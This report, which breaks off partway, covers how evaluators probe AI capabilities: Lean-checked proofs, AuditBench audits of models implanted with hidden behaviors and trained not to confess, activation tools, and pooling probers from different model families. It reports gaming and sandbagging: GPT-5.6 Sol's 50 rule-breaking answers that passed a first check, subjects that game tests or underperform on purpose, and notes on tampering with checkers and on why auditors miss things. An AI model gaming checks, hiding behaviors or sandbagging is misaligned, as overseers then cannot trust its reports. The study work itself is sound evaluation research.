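With the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a checker can verify answers that the people who pose the problem could not produce. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions, and how many edges it takes to walk from one corner to the farthest corner. The original Hirsch conjecture was that a polytope with *n* sides in *d* dimensions never needs more than *n* − *d* edges. A cube has six sides in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart, which is within the limit of 6 − 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010.

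Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in *n* and *d* limits the distance. The answer matters for the simplex method, a standard way to solve optimization problems by moving from corner to corner. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that he posed the question in 2010 for Polymath3, an open online collaboration that tried to answer it but did not succeed. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that no such polynomial exists.

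A program that tests constructed objects could not have confirmed this result. The original conjecture sets an exact limit, so one polytope can refute it, and Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4* poses finding a four-dimensional counterexample as a checkable task. But showing that distances grow faster than every polynomial takes an infinite family of polytopes and a proof about all of its members. The members are also far too large to write down. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports that the smallest has 10<sup>10<sup>19</sup></sup> dimensions, a figure obtained by consulting a model.

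Lean can check such a proof because the proof is finite. Huiberts, who researches the simplex method, had not read the proof when she wrote about it, but she accepted the result because it came with a Lean certificate. A prober would need less expertise than Huiberts has. It would have to state the conjecture correctly in Lean, submit it to the subject and run the checker.

### What a failure can mean

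A checked solution to an open problem is strong evidence of ability, but a failure is much harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that 10% to 40% of FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution that its programs could accept, because the object a problem asks for may not exist or may be too large to check. In a set of 50, that would be 5 to 20 problems that no subject could pass.

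Lean removes part of this ambiguity by accepting disproofs, but it adds another, because a subject may find a correct argument and be unable to write it in Lean. This is a particular problem when the argument depends on standard results missing from Lean's library, which the subject then has to prove as well. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

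Success also depends partly on chance. Across all of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts, Astra resolved one conjecture in all six tries, but two others in only one of three tries each. A prober that gave Astra a single try at either of those two would probably have recorded a failure.

Failures are more informative on tasks with known solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of the ten HorizonMath problems that people had already solved. Its three failures on those problems show a limit, at least at that budget, whereas its failures on the open problems could have other explanations. Problems with known solutions are therefore more useful to a prober looking for things a subject cannot do, while open problems mainly reveal unexpected strengths.

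### Passing without the ability

A subject can also pass a test without having the ability the prober meant to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, gave 10 acceptable answers on HorizonMath. It gave another 50 that matched the required number but broke the rules on how to obtain it, and a second check rejected these. Without that check, its score would have been about 53% instead of 9%. Some loopholes may remain because a language model does the second check.

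Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness. A weak prober can mark them easily, but picking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose answers without seeing the questions. On MMLU, a widely used benchmark built from human exams with four options per question, it got 39% right, against 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo, it got 41%, against 10% for guessing. On a version of MMLU written entirely by a model, it got 61%. Wrong options written by a model seem to be especially easy to recognize, so a prober that writes its own may end up measuring how well the subject spots them.

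The weak point of a formal proof is the statement being proved. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement expresses what its writer meant. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose a conjecture is that the *n*-th term of some sequence of natural numbers never equals *n*, and the prober writes this as "the *n*-th term minus *n* is never 0". If any term is smaller than its position, the formal version is false, and the subject can disprove it in one line without resolving the original conjecture.

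The original wording can also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem that leaves the kind of "density" unspecified. An earlier AI system disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading remained open.

Faulty statements are probably easier to resolve than sound ones, so they make up a larger share of the successes than of the tasks. If 5% of a prober's statements are faulty, and a subject resolves 90% of those but only 25% of the sound ones, about one success in six is spurious. Short statements built from standard definitions are less likely to be faulty. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) cites a proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that OpenAI published in October 2026. The proof fills 199 pages, but its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the library's own definition of the function,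 which leaves little room for a mistake.

### Abilities that have no cheap check

Most important capabilities have no test like these. Even within mathematics, the approach works only for some questions. Epoch AI notes that its problems skew toward combinatorics and number theory because answers in those fields are often concrete objects, and that AI may be especially good at such problems. Lean can check much more, but only statements that its definitions can express.

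Checking answers takes much more work when no quick checker is available. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had five systems write ordinary proofs for ten problems that its contributors had already solved. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the proofs, and a prober that runs for thousands of rounds could not rely on that kind of grading.

Social abilities are even harder to check. Testing whether a subject can talk people out of a firmly held belief requires human participants, and the evaluator has to ask them again weeks later. Testing whether it can win someone's trust over months and then abuse it would take just as long, and no ethics board would approve the experiment. Some dangerous abilities, such as planning a chemical attack, could be fully tested only by causing the harm. Evaluators can use quizzes about the relevant facts,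 which are easy to mark, but knowing the facts is only part of being able to act on them.

A prober that keeps only findings a program can confirm will tend to fill its archive with findings about mathematics and code. If the archive contains nothing about manipulation, that will reflect the available checkers more than the subject's behavior. An evaluator can guard against this distortion by listing separately the areas the prober had no way to check.

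### Can a weak prober write its own checker?

Experts often make mistakes when they write these checks. The original FrontierMath benchmark consists of hundreds of problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, each with a known answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of those problems. A month later, Epoch AI removed two of its open problems because their checking programs would not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. A weak prober is unlikely to do better than experts at writing such complicated programs.

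But a task can be extremely hard to solve and have a very short checker. Factoring needs only a multiplication and a comparison, and the checker for Hadamard matrices takes a few lines. No experiment described here measured how often a weak prober writes a sound checker, but it should have a reasonable chance of getting programs this short right. The prober should choose tasks partly because they are simple to check, and use a tested tool such as Lean where it can. With Lean, it still has to get the formal statement right. People reviewed all 44 conjectures that the Gemini system resolved and found no translation errors. Among the conjectures that Claude resolved, however, the second checker exposed an unusual defect in five formal statements.

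Before using a checker, an evaluator can try it on answers whose correctness is already known. For the Hadamard problem, this could start with a table small enough to check by eye:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two rows of the table agree in exactly two of the four places, so the checker should accept it. The checker should also accept the table with its rows reordered, since a checker that rejects unfamiliar versions of a right answer will report errors the subject didn't make. It should reject the table with one entry changed, which is as close as a wrong answer can be to a right one.

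The most useful wrong answers break one rule and satisfy all the others. This checker is commonly written to multiply two rows entry by entry and test whether the products add up to 0. A table filled with zeros passes that test for every pair of rows, so the checker must also confirm that each entry is +1 or −1. The prober may overlook this second check, but it can ask another model to look for wrong answers that the checker accepts. A strong subject may still find such a gap, as GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 disallowed answers suggest.

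A strong subject might also interfere with the checking program, so the evaluator should run the program where the subject cannot reach it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a separate system receives only the text of the proof. It compares the statement being proved with a protected copy, allows no extra assumptions and rechecks the whole proof from the beginning.

How many trial answers a checker needs depends on how rare the real findings are, for the reasons given earlier about false positives. Tests on small cases also miss some faults, because a program that handles a table of 4 rows may run out of time or memory on a much larger object. In September 2026 Epoch AI withdrew a problem because it was no longer confident that any counterexample would be small enough for its program to check.

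## Tools that help the prober investigate

A checker can determine whether the subject answered a question correctly, but the prober still has to come up with the question. Other tools help the prober decide what to investigate by showing it more about the subject than an ordinary conversation would. The main ones are batches of varied prompts, search over training data and views of the subject's internal activations.

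The prober gives a short hint to a helper model, which writes a batch of perhaps 20 or 100 different prompts. A program runs the subject on all of them and returns each prompt with its reply, so the prober can scan the whole set for anything odd.

Training-data search lets the prober look through the documents the developer used to train the subject. A semantic search matches meaning rather than exact words, so a query about flattery can find a document that never uses the word. Outside evaluators rarely have access to this data.

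As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some tools translate these into readable form, such as a list of the topics that seem active at each word, which may include topics the model never mentions. The prober needs the subject's weights to use these tools, so outside evaluators can usually use them only on open-weight models.

### Thirteen configurations on 56 subjects

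Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to find out which tools help. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with four versions for each of 14 hidden behaviors. The researchers implanted the behavior by training each model on either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method used only evasive replies as examples, while the stronger one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

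The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could always chat with the subject. The researchers tested this default setup and 12 others that each added one tool. They audited every subject 16 times in each configuration, for 896 audits per configuration and more than 11,600 in all. At the end of each audit, the agent submitted up to ten guesses, and another model judged whether any matched the hidden behavior.

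The default agent succeeded in 35.5% of its audits. It did well on behaviors that appear in nearly every reply, such as flattery and self-promotion, and badly on those that need a particular trigger. The three best tools all relied on a helper model to write batches of prompts:

| Configuration | What the subject has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default agent | Take part in an ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
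| Batch prefilling | Continue a reply whose first words the helper has written, such as a fake debug log | 51.6% |
| Batch user sampling | Write the user's next message instead of its own reply | 53.2% |
| Batch text completion | Continue a plain document with no conversation around it | 58.0% |

These figures come from a rerun after the researchers fixed faulty training data. Sheshadri and colleagues published similar results in March 2026, with about 37% for the default agent and more than 50% for the best tools. All three batch tools need more control over the prompt format than many commercial services allow.

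The helper was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gain did not come from a more capable model. This suggests that a weak prober can find more when a program makes it try many different prompts. But the budgets did not match, because the tool's output was not counted. A batch of 100 replies can contain 12,800 tokens, so the agent could see more text in two batches than its entire allowance of 25,000 tokens. Giving the default agent a larger allowance might have closed part of the gap.

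For some behaviors, a larger allowance seems unlikely to be enough. One subject gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. The default agent rarely discovered this, and no view of the activations helped. Batch user sampling, which has the subject write user messages, produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as such a user, compared the replies with those other users got, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one version and all 16 of another. The tool worked because the subject reproduced the kind of user it had learned about in training.

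### Reading and changing activations

Five of the configurations let the agent see or alter what happened inside the subject. Sparse autoencoders split the subject's activations into features with short labels, such as a topic. The logit lens shows which words the subject ranks as most likely partway through its computation. An activation oracle is a second model that describes activations in plain language. The other two configurations used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations to push the subject toward honesty or confession.

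The activation oracle did best of the five. Its most striking success was with a subject that argues against AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The default agent identified this behavior in none of 16 audits in the first results and in one audit in the rerun. With the oracle, the agent identified it in 14 of 16.

That case is less impressive because batch user sampling found the same behavior in all 16 audits without access to activations. The subject was also one of 12 that the researchers used to design and tune their tools, so the oracle may do less well on subjects that weren't used for tuning. Sparse autoencoders succeeded in only 3 of 16 audits. Even against a default agent with no successes, that is weak evidence that they help, because if they made no difference, all three successes would still come from the audits that used them about 11% of the time.

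The results also depended on how the subject had learned its behavior. Most tools, including those that read activations, helped with subjects trained on documents. But with subjects trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, agents with an extra tool often did worse than the default agent. Testing a tool only on document-trained subjects would therefore overstate how much it helps.

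### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools produce good evidence about a hidden behavior but don't help the agent that uses them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

Agents underuse good tools. When the agent had user sampling but no helper to run it in batches, it typically tried the tool five to ten times and then went back to ordinary questions, even when its instructions told it to use the tool often. It also used prefilling badly, starting the subject's reply with words the subject would probably have chosen anyway. The batch tools avoid both problems because a single call produces many varied attempts.

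Noise can also hide useful information. Subjects steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false confessions. Agents with Petri's summaries relied on them too heavily and missed behaviors that the default agent would have found. Boyer notes a similar result in Anthropic's 2025 work, where an agent that writes tests for a known behavior did worse when it also received a prompt that triggers the behavior.

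The remaining cause is that the agent may see the evidence but not form the right hypothesis. One AuditBench subject writes code that passes specific tests without solving the general problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which is a strong hint. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, but never checked whether the subject was writing its answers to fit the tests.

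A weak prober is likely to have the most trouble with this step. AuditBench did not test a prober weaker than its subject, since its prober, Claude Haiku 4.5, is newer and probably more capable than the subject, Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve, which implies a wider gap for weaker agents. A weak prober may therefore gain more from a tool that returns plain examples of the subject's behavior than from one that returns hundreds of feature labels to interpret.

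### Measuring the gap

To measure the gap, an evaluator scores the tool's output alone and then scores the agent that uses the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues scored the output in two ways:

- **Evidence test.** Claude Sonnet 4.5, which knows the hidden behavior, reads each piece of output and decides whether it would point an uninformed investigator in the right direction. The tool passes on a subject if at least 10% of its output does so.
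- **Single-reading test.** Claude Haiku 4.5, which does not know the behavior, reads all the output at once and makes ten guesses. The guesses face the same judge as the agent's.

If the same model does the single reading and runs the agent, differences in ability don't distort the comparison. Suppose a tool passes the evidence test on 16 of 20 subjects, a single reading gives the right answer on 11, and the agent with the tool succeeds on 7. The drop from 16 to 11 suggests that the model has trouble forming hypotheses. The further drop to 7 suggests that the agent calls the tool too rarely or gets distracted. If the agent also succeeds on 7 without the tool, the tool has not raised its success rate, even though the evidence it provides is good.

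The evidence test can be too generous because a judge who knows the answer may see hints that nobody else would notice. Running the same judge on output from a control subject shows how often this happens. The test can also be too strict. If only one reply in 50 fully reveals the behavior, the tool fails the 10% requirement, even though a careful prober could succeed with that reply.

Both tests should use the output that the agent sees. In AuditBench's separate tests, the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle processed one short prompt, "What is your goal?", whereas the agent received results from 50 prompts. That mismatch could account for part of any difference in scores. Saving the tool's output during each audit and scoring it afterward avoids the problem, and the same records show how often the agent called the tool and what it did next.

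### What ten guesses do to the success rate

The agent's instructions encourage it to submit close to ten guesses if it has evidence for that many, so submitting a standard list of suspicions could raise its success rate considerably. If the list covered 3 of the 14 behaviors, an agent that submitted it every time would succeed on 12 of the 56 subjects, or 21%, without investigating anything.

Every configuration allows ten guesses per audit, so the differences between tools are more reliable than the success rates themselves. But allowing ten guesses may favor some tools over others. A batch of 100 varied replies can suggest many possible behaviors, and the agent can submit most of them, while a tool that points clearly to one behavior gains little from the extra guesses. The ranking could be different with only one guess per audit.

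The allowance also leaves someone else with many guesses to check. In 100 audits, an agent with a 58% success rate can submit 1,000 guesses, of which perhaps 58, or about 6%, describe the planted behavior. In a real investigation, nobody would know which guesses were correct without checking them.

Some of the other guesses may describe real behaviors that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues had a model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for such behaviors. It found that many subjects continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. The cause was the faulty data in the stronger training against confession, which led to the rerun. An agent would have received no credit for reporting this discovery.

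A simple improvement is to have the agent rank its ten guesses, and to report both how often the top guess is right and how often any of the ten is. The agent should also audit controls with no hidden behavior, without being told whether there is anything to find. AuditBench's agent always knew that its subject had a hidden behavior, but a prober in a real investigation would not know that.

### Why Anthropic's earlier results favored other tools

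The July 2025 results seem to conflict with AuditBench. In the game with the secret goal, Anthropic found that semantic search over training data and views of internal activations were key to winning. According to Boyer's summary, the agent seemed to need at least one of the two. Three of the four human teams that had played the same game earlier found the goal. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

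The difference probably has a lot to do with what the agent had to find. An AuditBench agent has to name a behavior, which it can often do once it has seen the behavior in a reply. In the 2025 game, the agent had to find the common cause of the subject's many biases. Conversation could reveal the biases, but the explanation was in synthetic documents in the subject's training data, where an agent that could search the data could read it.

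Another part of the same project supports this explanation. Anthropic built a separate agent that talked with subjects whose instructions each included one of ten unwanted behaviors. According to Boyer, the agent tried 255 opening ideas twice each and kept the 60 most worrying conversations. It exposed seven of the ten behaviors without searching training data or reading activations, though a person still had to review the conversations.

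The two projects also gave their agents different tools. AuditBench had no training-data search, and Boyer's list of tools for the 2025 game has no batch generator, so each comparison lacked a tool that did well in the other. AuditBench's activation tools, except for steering, returned fixed results for 50 standard prompts, and the agent could not apply them to a conversation that looked suspicious.

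Finally, the 2025 subject had learned its secret from documents, and AuditBench also found activation tools more useful on subjects of that kind. Part of the tools' success in 2025 may also have depended on someone limiting them to the right data, since Boyer reports that the agent did far worse when its activation tools covered all three sets of training data. AuditBench is the better guide to how well a tool works in general because it has many more subjects, but the 2025 game is more relevant to tracing a behavior to its origin in training.

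### From hidden behaviors to unknown capabilities

AuditBench's subjects have planted behaviors but no planted abilities, so its results are only indirect evidence about capability probing. The batch tools should help a prober cover more topics, just as they helped the agent try more situations. They are less likely to help it write harder prompts, because a helper no stronger than the prober can write 100 varied prompts that are each too easy to show what a strong subject can do.

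Some successes are also harder to recognize than others. An agent that sees a subject praise one group of users and not another has direct evidence of the behavior, but a prober that gets a long proof from a subject has learned little until an answer checker confirms it.

Much of what worked in AuditBench also depended on recent, concentrated training. For example, the subject that favored Anthropic's researchers generated fictional users from Anthropic because its training was full of them. A capability that a model picked up from millions of scattered documents may leave no such trace. Searching the training data could still turn up topics to test, such as a rare language that appears unexpectedly often. Activation tools could also turn up topics, but finding a feature for chess does not show how well the subject plays.

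The behaviors closest to capabilities were among the hardest to find. In the 2025 tests, Anthropic's agent had only conversation tools. The two behaviors it never identified, gaming programming tests and deliberately doing poor research, appear only when the subject does substantial technical work. Boyer reports that on real models, an Anthropic agent with more tools found harmful content but missed subtler behaviors such as blackmail.

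Access to weights may matter more when a subject hides an ability. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. Auditors who could see only the models' outputs failed. A prober limited to outputs should therefore not treat poor performance as proof that an ability is absent.

### Deciding whether to admit a tool

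An evaluator can admit a tool in three steps:

1. **Test it alone.** Apply the evidence and single-reading tests to subjects with known behaviors and to matching controls. Confirm first that the subjects really show those behaviors. Kane and colleagues required a behavior to appear in more than half of the replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than in the original model. Only 7 of the 13 smaller AuditBench models they screened passed. Their own tool, which retrains a limited number of the subject's parameters, worked on all seven. If it had failed on the other six, nobody could have told whether the tool or the subject was at fault.
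2. **Test it in the agent.** Run the prober with and without the tool at a matched budget that includes tool output and helper calls. Use subjects that played no part in designing the tool and that learned their behaviors in different ways. If the tool did well alone but does not help here, read the transcripts to see which cause of the gap applies. Too little use may call for a batch version, while noise may call for a filter.
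3. **Count the discoveries made only with it.** Merge duplicates, verify what remains, and list the discoveries that the unaided prober missed. Compare that list with what a second unaided run adds to the first.

Suppose that the prober finds the hidden behavior in 15 of 40 subjects without the tool and in 16 with it. If 11 subjects are found in both runs, five are found only with the tool. But if a second run without the tool finds three subjects that the first one missed, the evidence for the tool is only the difference of two between five new discoveries and three.

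The evaluator can settle this by repeating the audits on those five subjects. If the unaided prober fails all of 30 more audits of one subject, its chance of success there is probably below 10% per audit. If it succeeds in half of the repeated audits of that subject with a tool, the tool has made a previously unlikely discovery practical. The tool is then worth keeping even if it lowers the prober's overall success rate. In that case, the evaluator should provide it in only some runs, so that the prober can still make the discoveries that the tool would distract it from.

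## Pooling probers from different model families

A *cross-family pool* combines probers from different developers or training lineages, in the hope that each will propose tasks the others would miss. Adding a tool, by contrast, gives a prober more to examine but leaves the same model choosing the tasks. Each member of a pool needs its own budget, so the pool is worthwhile only if its members find different things.

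### When a second prober adds reach

Suppose that a subject has many failures and that each of two probers finds 30% of them in a run. Pick one failure at random. To get the chance that at least one prober finds it, add their separate chances and subtract the chance that both find it, which the sum counts twice:

*P*(at least one) = 0.3 + 0.3 − *P*(both).

When two yes-or-no outcomes each have probability *p*, their correlation is

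*ρ* = (*P*(both) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.3, this gives *P*(both) = 0.09 + 0.21*ρ*, and therefore

*P*(at least one) = 0.51 − 0.21*ρ*.

If the probers succeed independently, *ρ* is 0 and the pair finds 51% of the failures. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair finds about 41%. If they always succeed together, *ρ* is 1 and the pair finds 30%, so the second prober adds nothing. The pair finds the most, 60%, if the two probers never find the same failure, in which case *ρ* is −0.43.

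Adding a prober from a different model family should be compared with running the first prober again at the same cost. Suppose the subject has 100 failures. Prober A has a 60% chance of finding each of 50 of them in a run and no chance of finding the rest. One run finds 30 on average, and two runs find 50 × (1 − 0.4²) = 42. Prober B also has a 60% chance of finding each of 50 failures, but A can find only 25 of those. One run of each finds 51 on average, so B adds 21 discoveries where a second run of A would have added 12. The difference grows over a long search, because A alone can never find more than 50 failures and the pair can eventually find 75.

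A weaker prober may be worth adding later, even if it isn't at first. Suppose prober C has only a 20% chance per run of finding each of the 50 failures that A can never find, so its first run finds 10 on average. A's second run would add 12, which is slightly better. But A's third run would add only about 5, while C's first run would still add 10.

### Replacing GPT-4o with Claude as the prober

In the two long runs that Lu and colleagues made with GPT-4o as the subject, changing the prober from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased the output from 1,330 tasks in 25 clusters to 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters.

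Sonnet's run cost roughly $675, about 50% more than GPT-4o's $450. The difference would have paid for about 2,500 more GPT-4o generations. If a fifth of its proposals had continued to pass the filter, GPT-4o would have ended with about 1,830 tasks, still far fewer than Sonnet.

The cluster counts are weaker evidence of reach than they seem. The clustering algorithm required at least 16 tasks to form a cluster, so a topic with 10 tasks in one archive and 20 in the other could count only for the archive with 20. Sonnet's archive had 2.2 times as many tasks and 1.8 times as many clusters, which could happen even if both probers covered the same topics. Some of the clusters are also closely related. Three of Sonnet's have "biomimetic" in their names, in addition to the nine with "quantum". Clustering random samples of 1,330 tasks from Sonnet's archive would have removed the effect of size.

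The counts also don't measure overlap, since Sonnet's 46 clusters might include all 25 of GPT-4o's or none of them. Lu and colleagues therefore put both sets of tasks on a single map, with similar tasks close together. Sonnet's tasks covered broadly the same areas as GPT-4o's, plus others that were mostly open-ended or creative. Judging by this map, GPT-4o would add few topics to Sonnet's archive, while GPT-4o's own archive would gain topics from Sonnet.

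GPT-4o returned to much the same areas when restarted, so switching to a different model seems to uncover topics that a restart does not. The evidence is only suggestive, because the restarted runs were much shorter and a flat map distorts the distances between tasks.

New topics don't necessarily lead to new discoveries. According to the automated scoring, GPT-4o passed about 89% of its own tasks and 90% of Sonnet's. The number of recorded failures rose from about 140 to about 290, roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. Lu and colleagues highlight one failure from Sonnet's run in which GPT-4o had to make a cipher out of color words but used animals such as "dog" and "cat". GPT-4o's own archive already included a similar failure, in which it rearranged a sentence as instructed but didn't follow the last instruction to replace "dog" with "cat". An evaluator who merges findings by what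 they test might count these two failures as one discovery.

Only the proposing model changed in this experiment. GPT-4o still judged the open-ended answers, so a mistake it could not recognize in its own work would have stayed hidden whichever model wrote the task. People reviewed a sample of GPT-4o's tasks but none of Sonnet's, so the share of valid tasks in the larger archive is unknown. Lu and colleagues recommend using several probers together but did not test a pool.

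### Models from different developers make similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Picking among the wrong options at random would have given 33%. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

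Choosing models from different companies reduced this agreement only slightly. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second. On the first leaderboard, accuracy had a larger effect than company, and a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 points more often. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

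Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option will attract many people as well as many models, and an error in the answer key makes every model that answers correctly appear to make the same mistake. The comparison with random choice therefore overstates how much the models have in common.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right.

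A finding by one member of a pool of probers counts if a verifier confirms it, so the pool doesn't have to vote. The 98.4% is therefore closer to what a pool could use, but lucky guesses inflate it. If every question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75<sup>15</sup>). Without a verifier, there would be no way to tell which guess was right.

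Proposing tasks is more like open-ended writing than answering multiple-choice questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' answers to open-ended requests from real users and concluded that different models tend to produce similar responses. In its best-known example, the responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) applied the same kind of embedding comparison to 38 models from 20 providers, using 100 prompts from the same collection. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.61 to 0.84, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

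Answers to the same request naturally have a lot in common, so such figures are hard to interpret. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original study used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline. With a stricter baseline, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, but some remained. They also found that the metaphors about time do not form two clusters, and they leave open whether the effect is real.

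In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that different models' responses to three sets of open-ended prompts varied more than repeated responses from a single model, even though most of the models came from a few base families. So adding a second model to a pool can bring more variety than rerunning the first, even if the two are more similar than their developers' names suggest.

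### Measuring how alike two models are

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. Unrelated models would both be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), for a total of 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 would mean they agree no more often than unrelated models would. The full version also uses the probability each model gives each option.

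Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result. A pool of the strongest available models may therefore share many mistakes. Weaker models' mistakes are less alike, but some of that difference may come from random guessing, which adds variety but no knowledge.

Similarity also affects which model should check the findings. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model got 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama got 51%. When two members of a pool are alike, one's confirmation of the other's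 finding is weak evidence. A prober that resembles the subject is also likely to accept the subject's mistakes.

Computing CAPA requires the models' answers to a shared set of test questions. Tieman and Markou's measure needs only open-ended text, which is closer to what a prober produces. It works as follows:

1. Compress two models' answers to the same prompt, first separately and then joined together. If they take up 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes when joined, their distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. The more patterns they share, the smaller the joined file.
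2. Scramble the characters within each answer and measure the distance again. The scrambled answers have the same lengths and the same characters as the originals, so this distance reflects only those properties.
3. Remove the part of the original distance that the scrambled answers predict, and average the rest over all the prompts.

Tieman and Markou call the result inferred generative-process diversity because they intend it to reflect how differently two models produce text. They tested whether it predicts shared mistakes on ten benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Models that differed more on the measure shared fewer wrong answers, even with differences in meaning and ability held constant. The association was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different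 from zero on only four. The average correlation shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 when they used two stronger embedding models to control for meaning.

The measure also helped in choosing groups of models. Tieman and Markou formed every possible group of five and selected the 200 most diverse on each benchmark. With majority voting, these groups gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct for groups of similar ability.

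A pool of probers needs only one success to make a discovery, so the more relevant figure is how often all five members fail. All five failed on only 0.39 fewer questions per 100 in the selected groups. Choosing diverse members may therefore help discovery less than it helps voting. All these tests used closed questions, and Tieman and Markou did not measure whether diverse models propose different tasks.

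### Getting more variety from one model

A pool should also have to beat a single model with a better prompt. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) improved variety by telling a model what kind of difference they wanted. They sorted requests into eight categories and wrote an instruction for each. For a mathematics problem, they asked for a different solution strategy, and for a story, they asked for changes in elements such as genre, tone or point of view.

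They tested this on 344 prompts with five models, collecting five responses to each prompt. On mathematics problems, a general request for different answers did not produce different solution strategies, while the specific instruction produced about two or three among the five responses. General requests for variety also did harm on factual questions with one correct answer, producing about two different answers on average. A prober told only to be different may likewise produce more wrong answer keys. Asking it for a task that requires a different skill is safer and more useful.

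The study also supports comparing what tasks test to check whether they overlap. Jain and colleagues asked people whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. Judgments by models told which kind of difference mattered correlated with people's judgments at about 0.9, compared with about 0.8 for embedding distance.

In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) tested two methods that need little extra compute on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models wrote stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, with 150 responses to each prompt. One method added a sentence asking the model to make its response stand out from others it might give. This raised the average distance between responses by 0.04 to 0.06, improved automatic measures of quality and used about 10% more tokens.

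In the other method, the model first listed five broad directions for the task in a single planning call. It then wrote 30 responses in each direction, writing each one without seeing the other responses. Combining both methods gave the best balance of variety, quality and cost. Showing the model earlier responses and asking for something different also produced varied sets, but cost much more because the model had to write the earlier responses first.

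A prober could use the planning method by listing areas to test and spending an equal share of its budget on each. However, the results are for creative writing, and the main measure of variety was average distance, which performed poorly in Su and colleagues' tests. Prompting also cannot supply knowledge that a model lacks. But it costs so little that an evaluator should try it before paying for a second model. Otherwise, the evaluator may credit the pool with variety that the first model could have produced alone.

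### Results from mixed pools

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI-MARS²*, compared single models and mixed groups on programming problems, giving each the same budget of 60 attempts per problem. The table shows how often at least one attempt passed all the tests, before any joint training:

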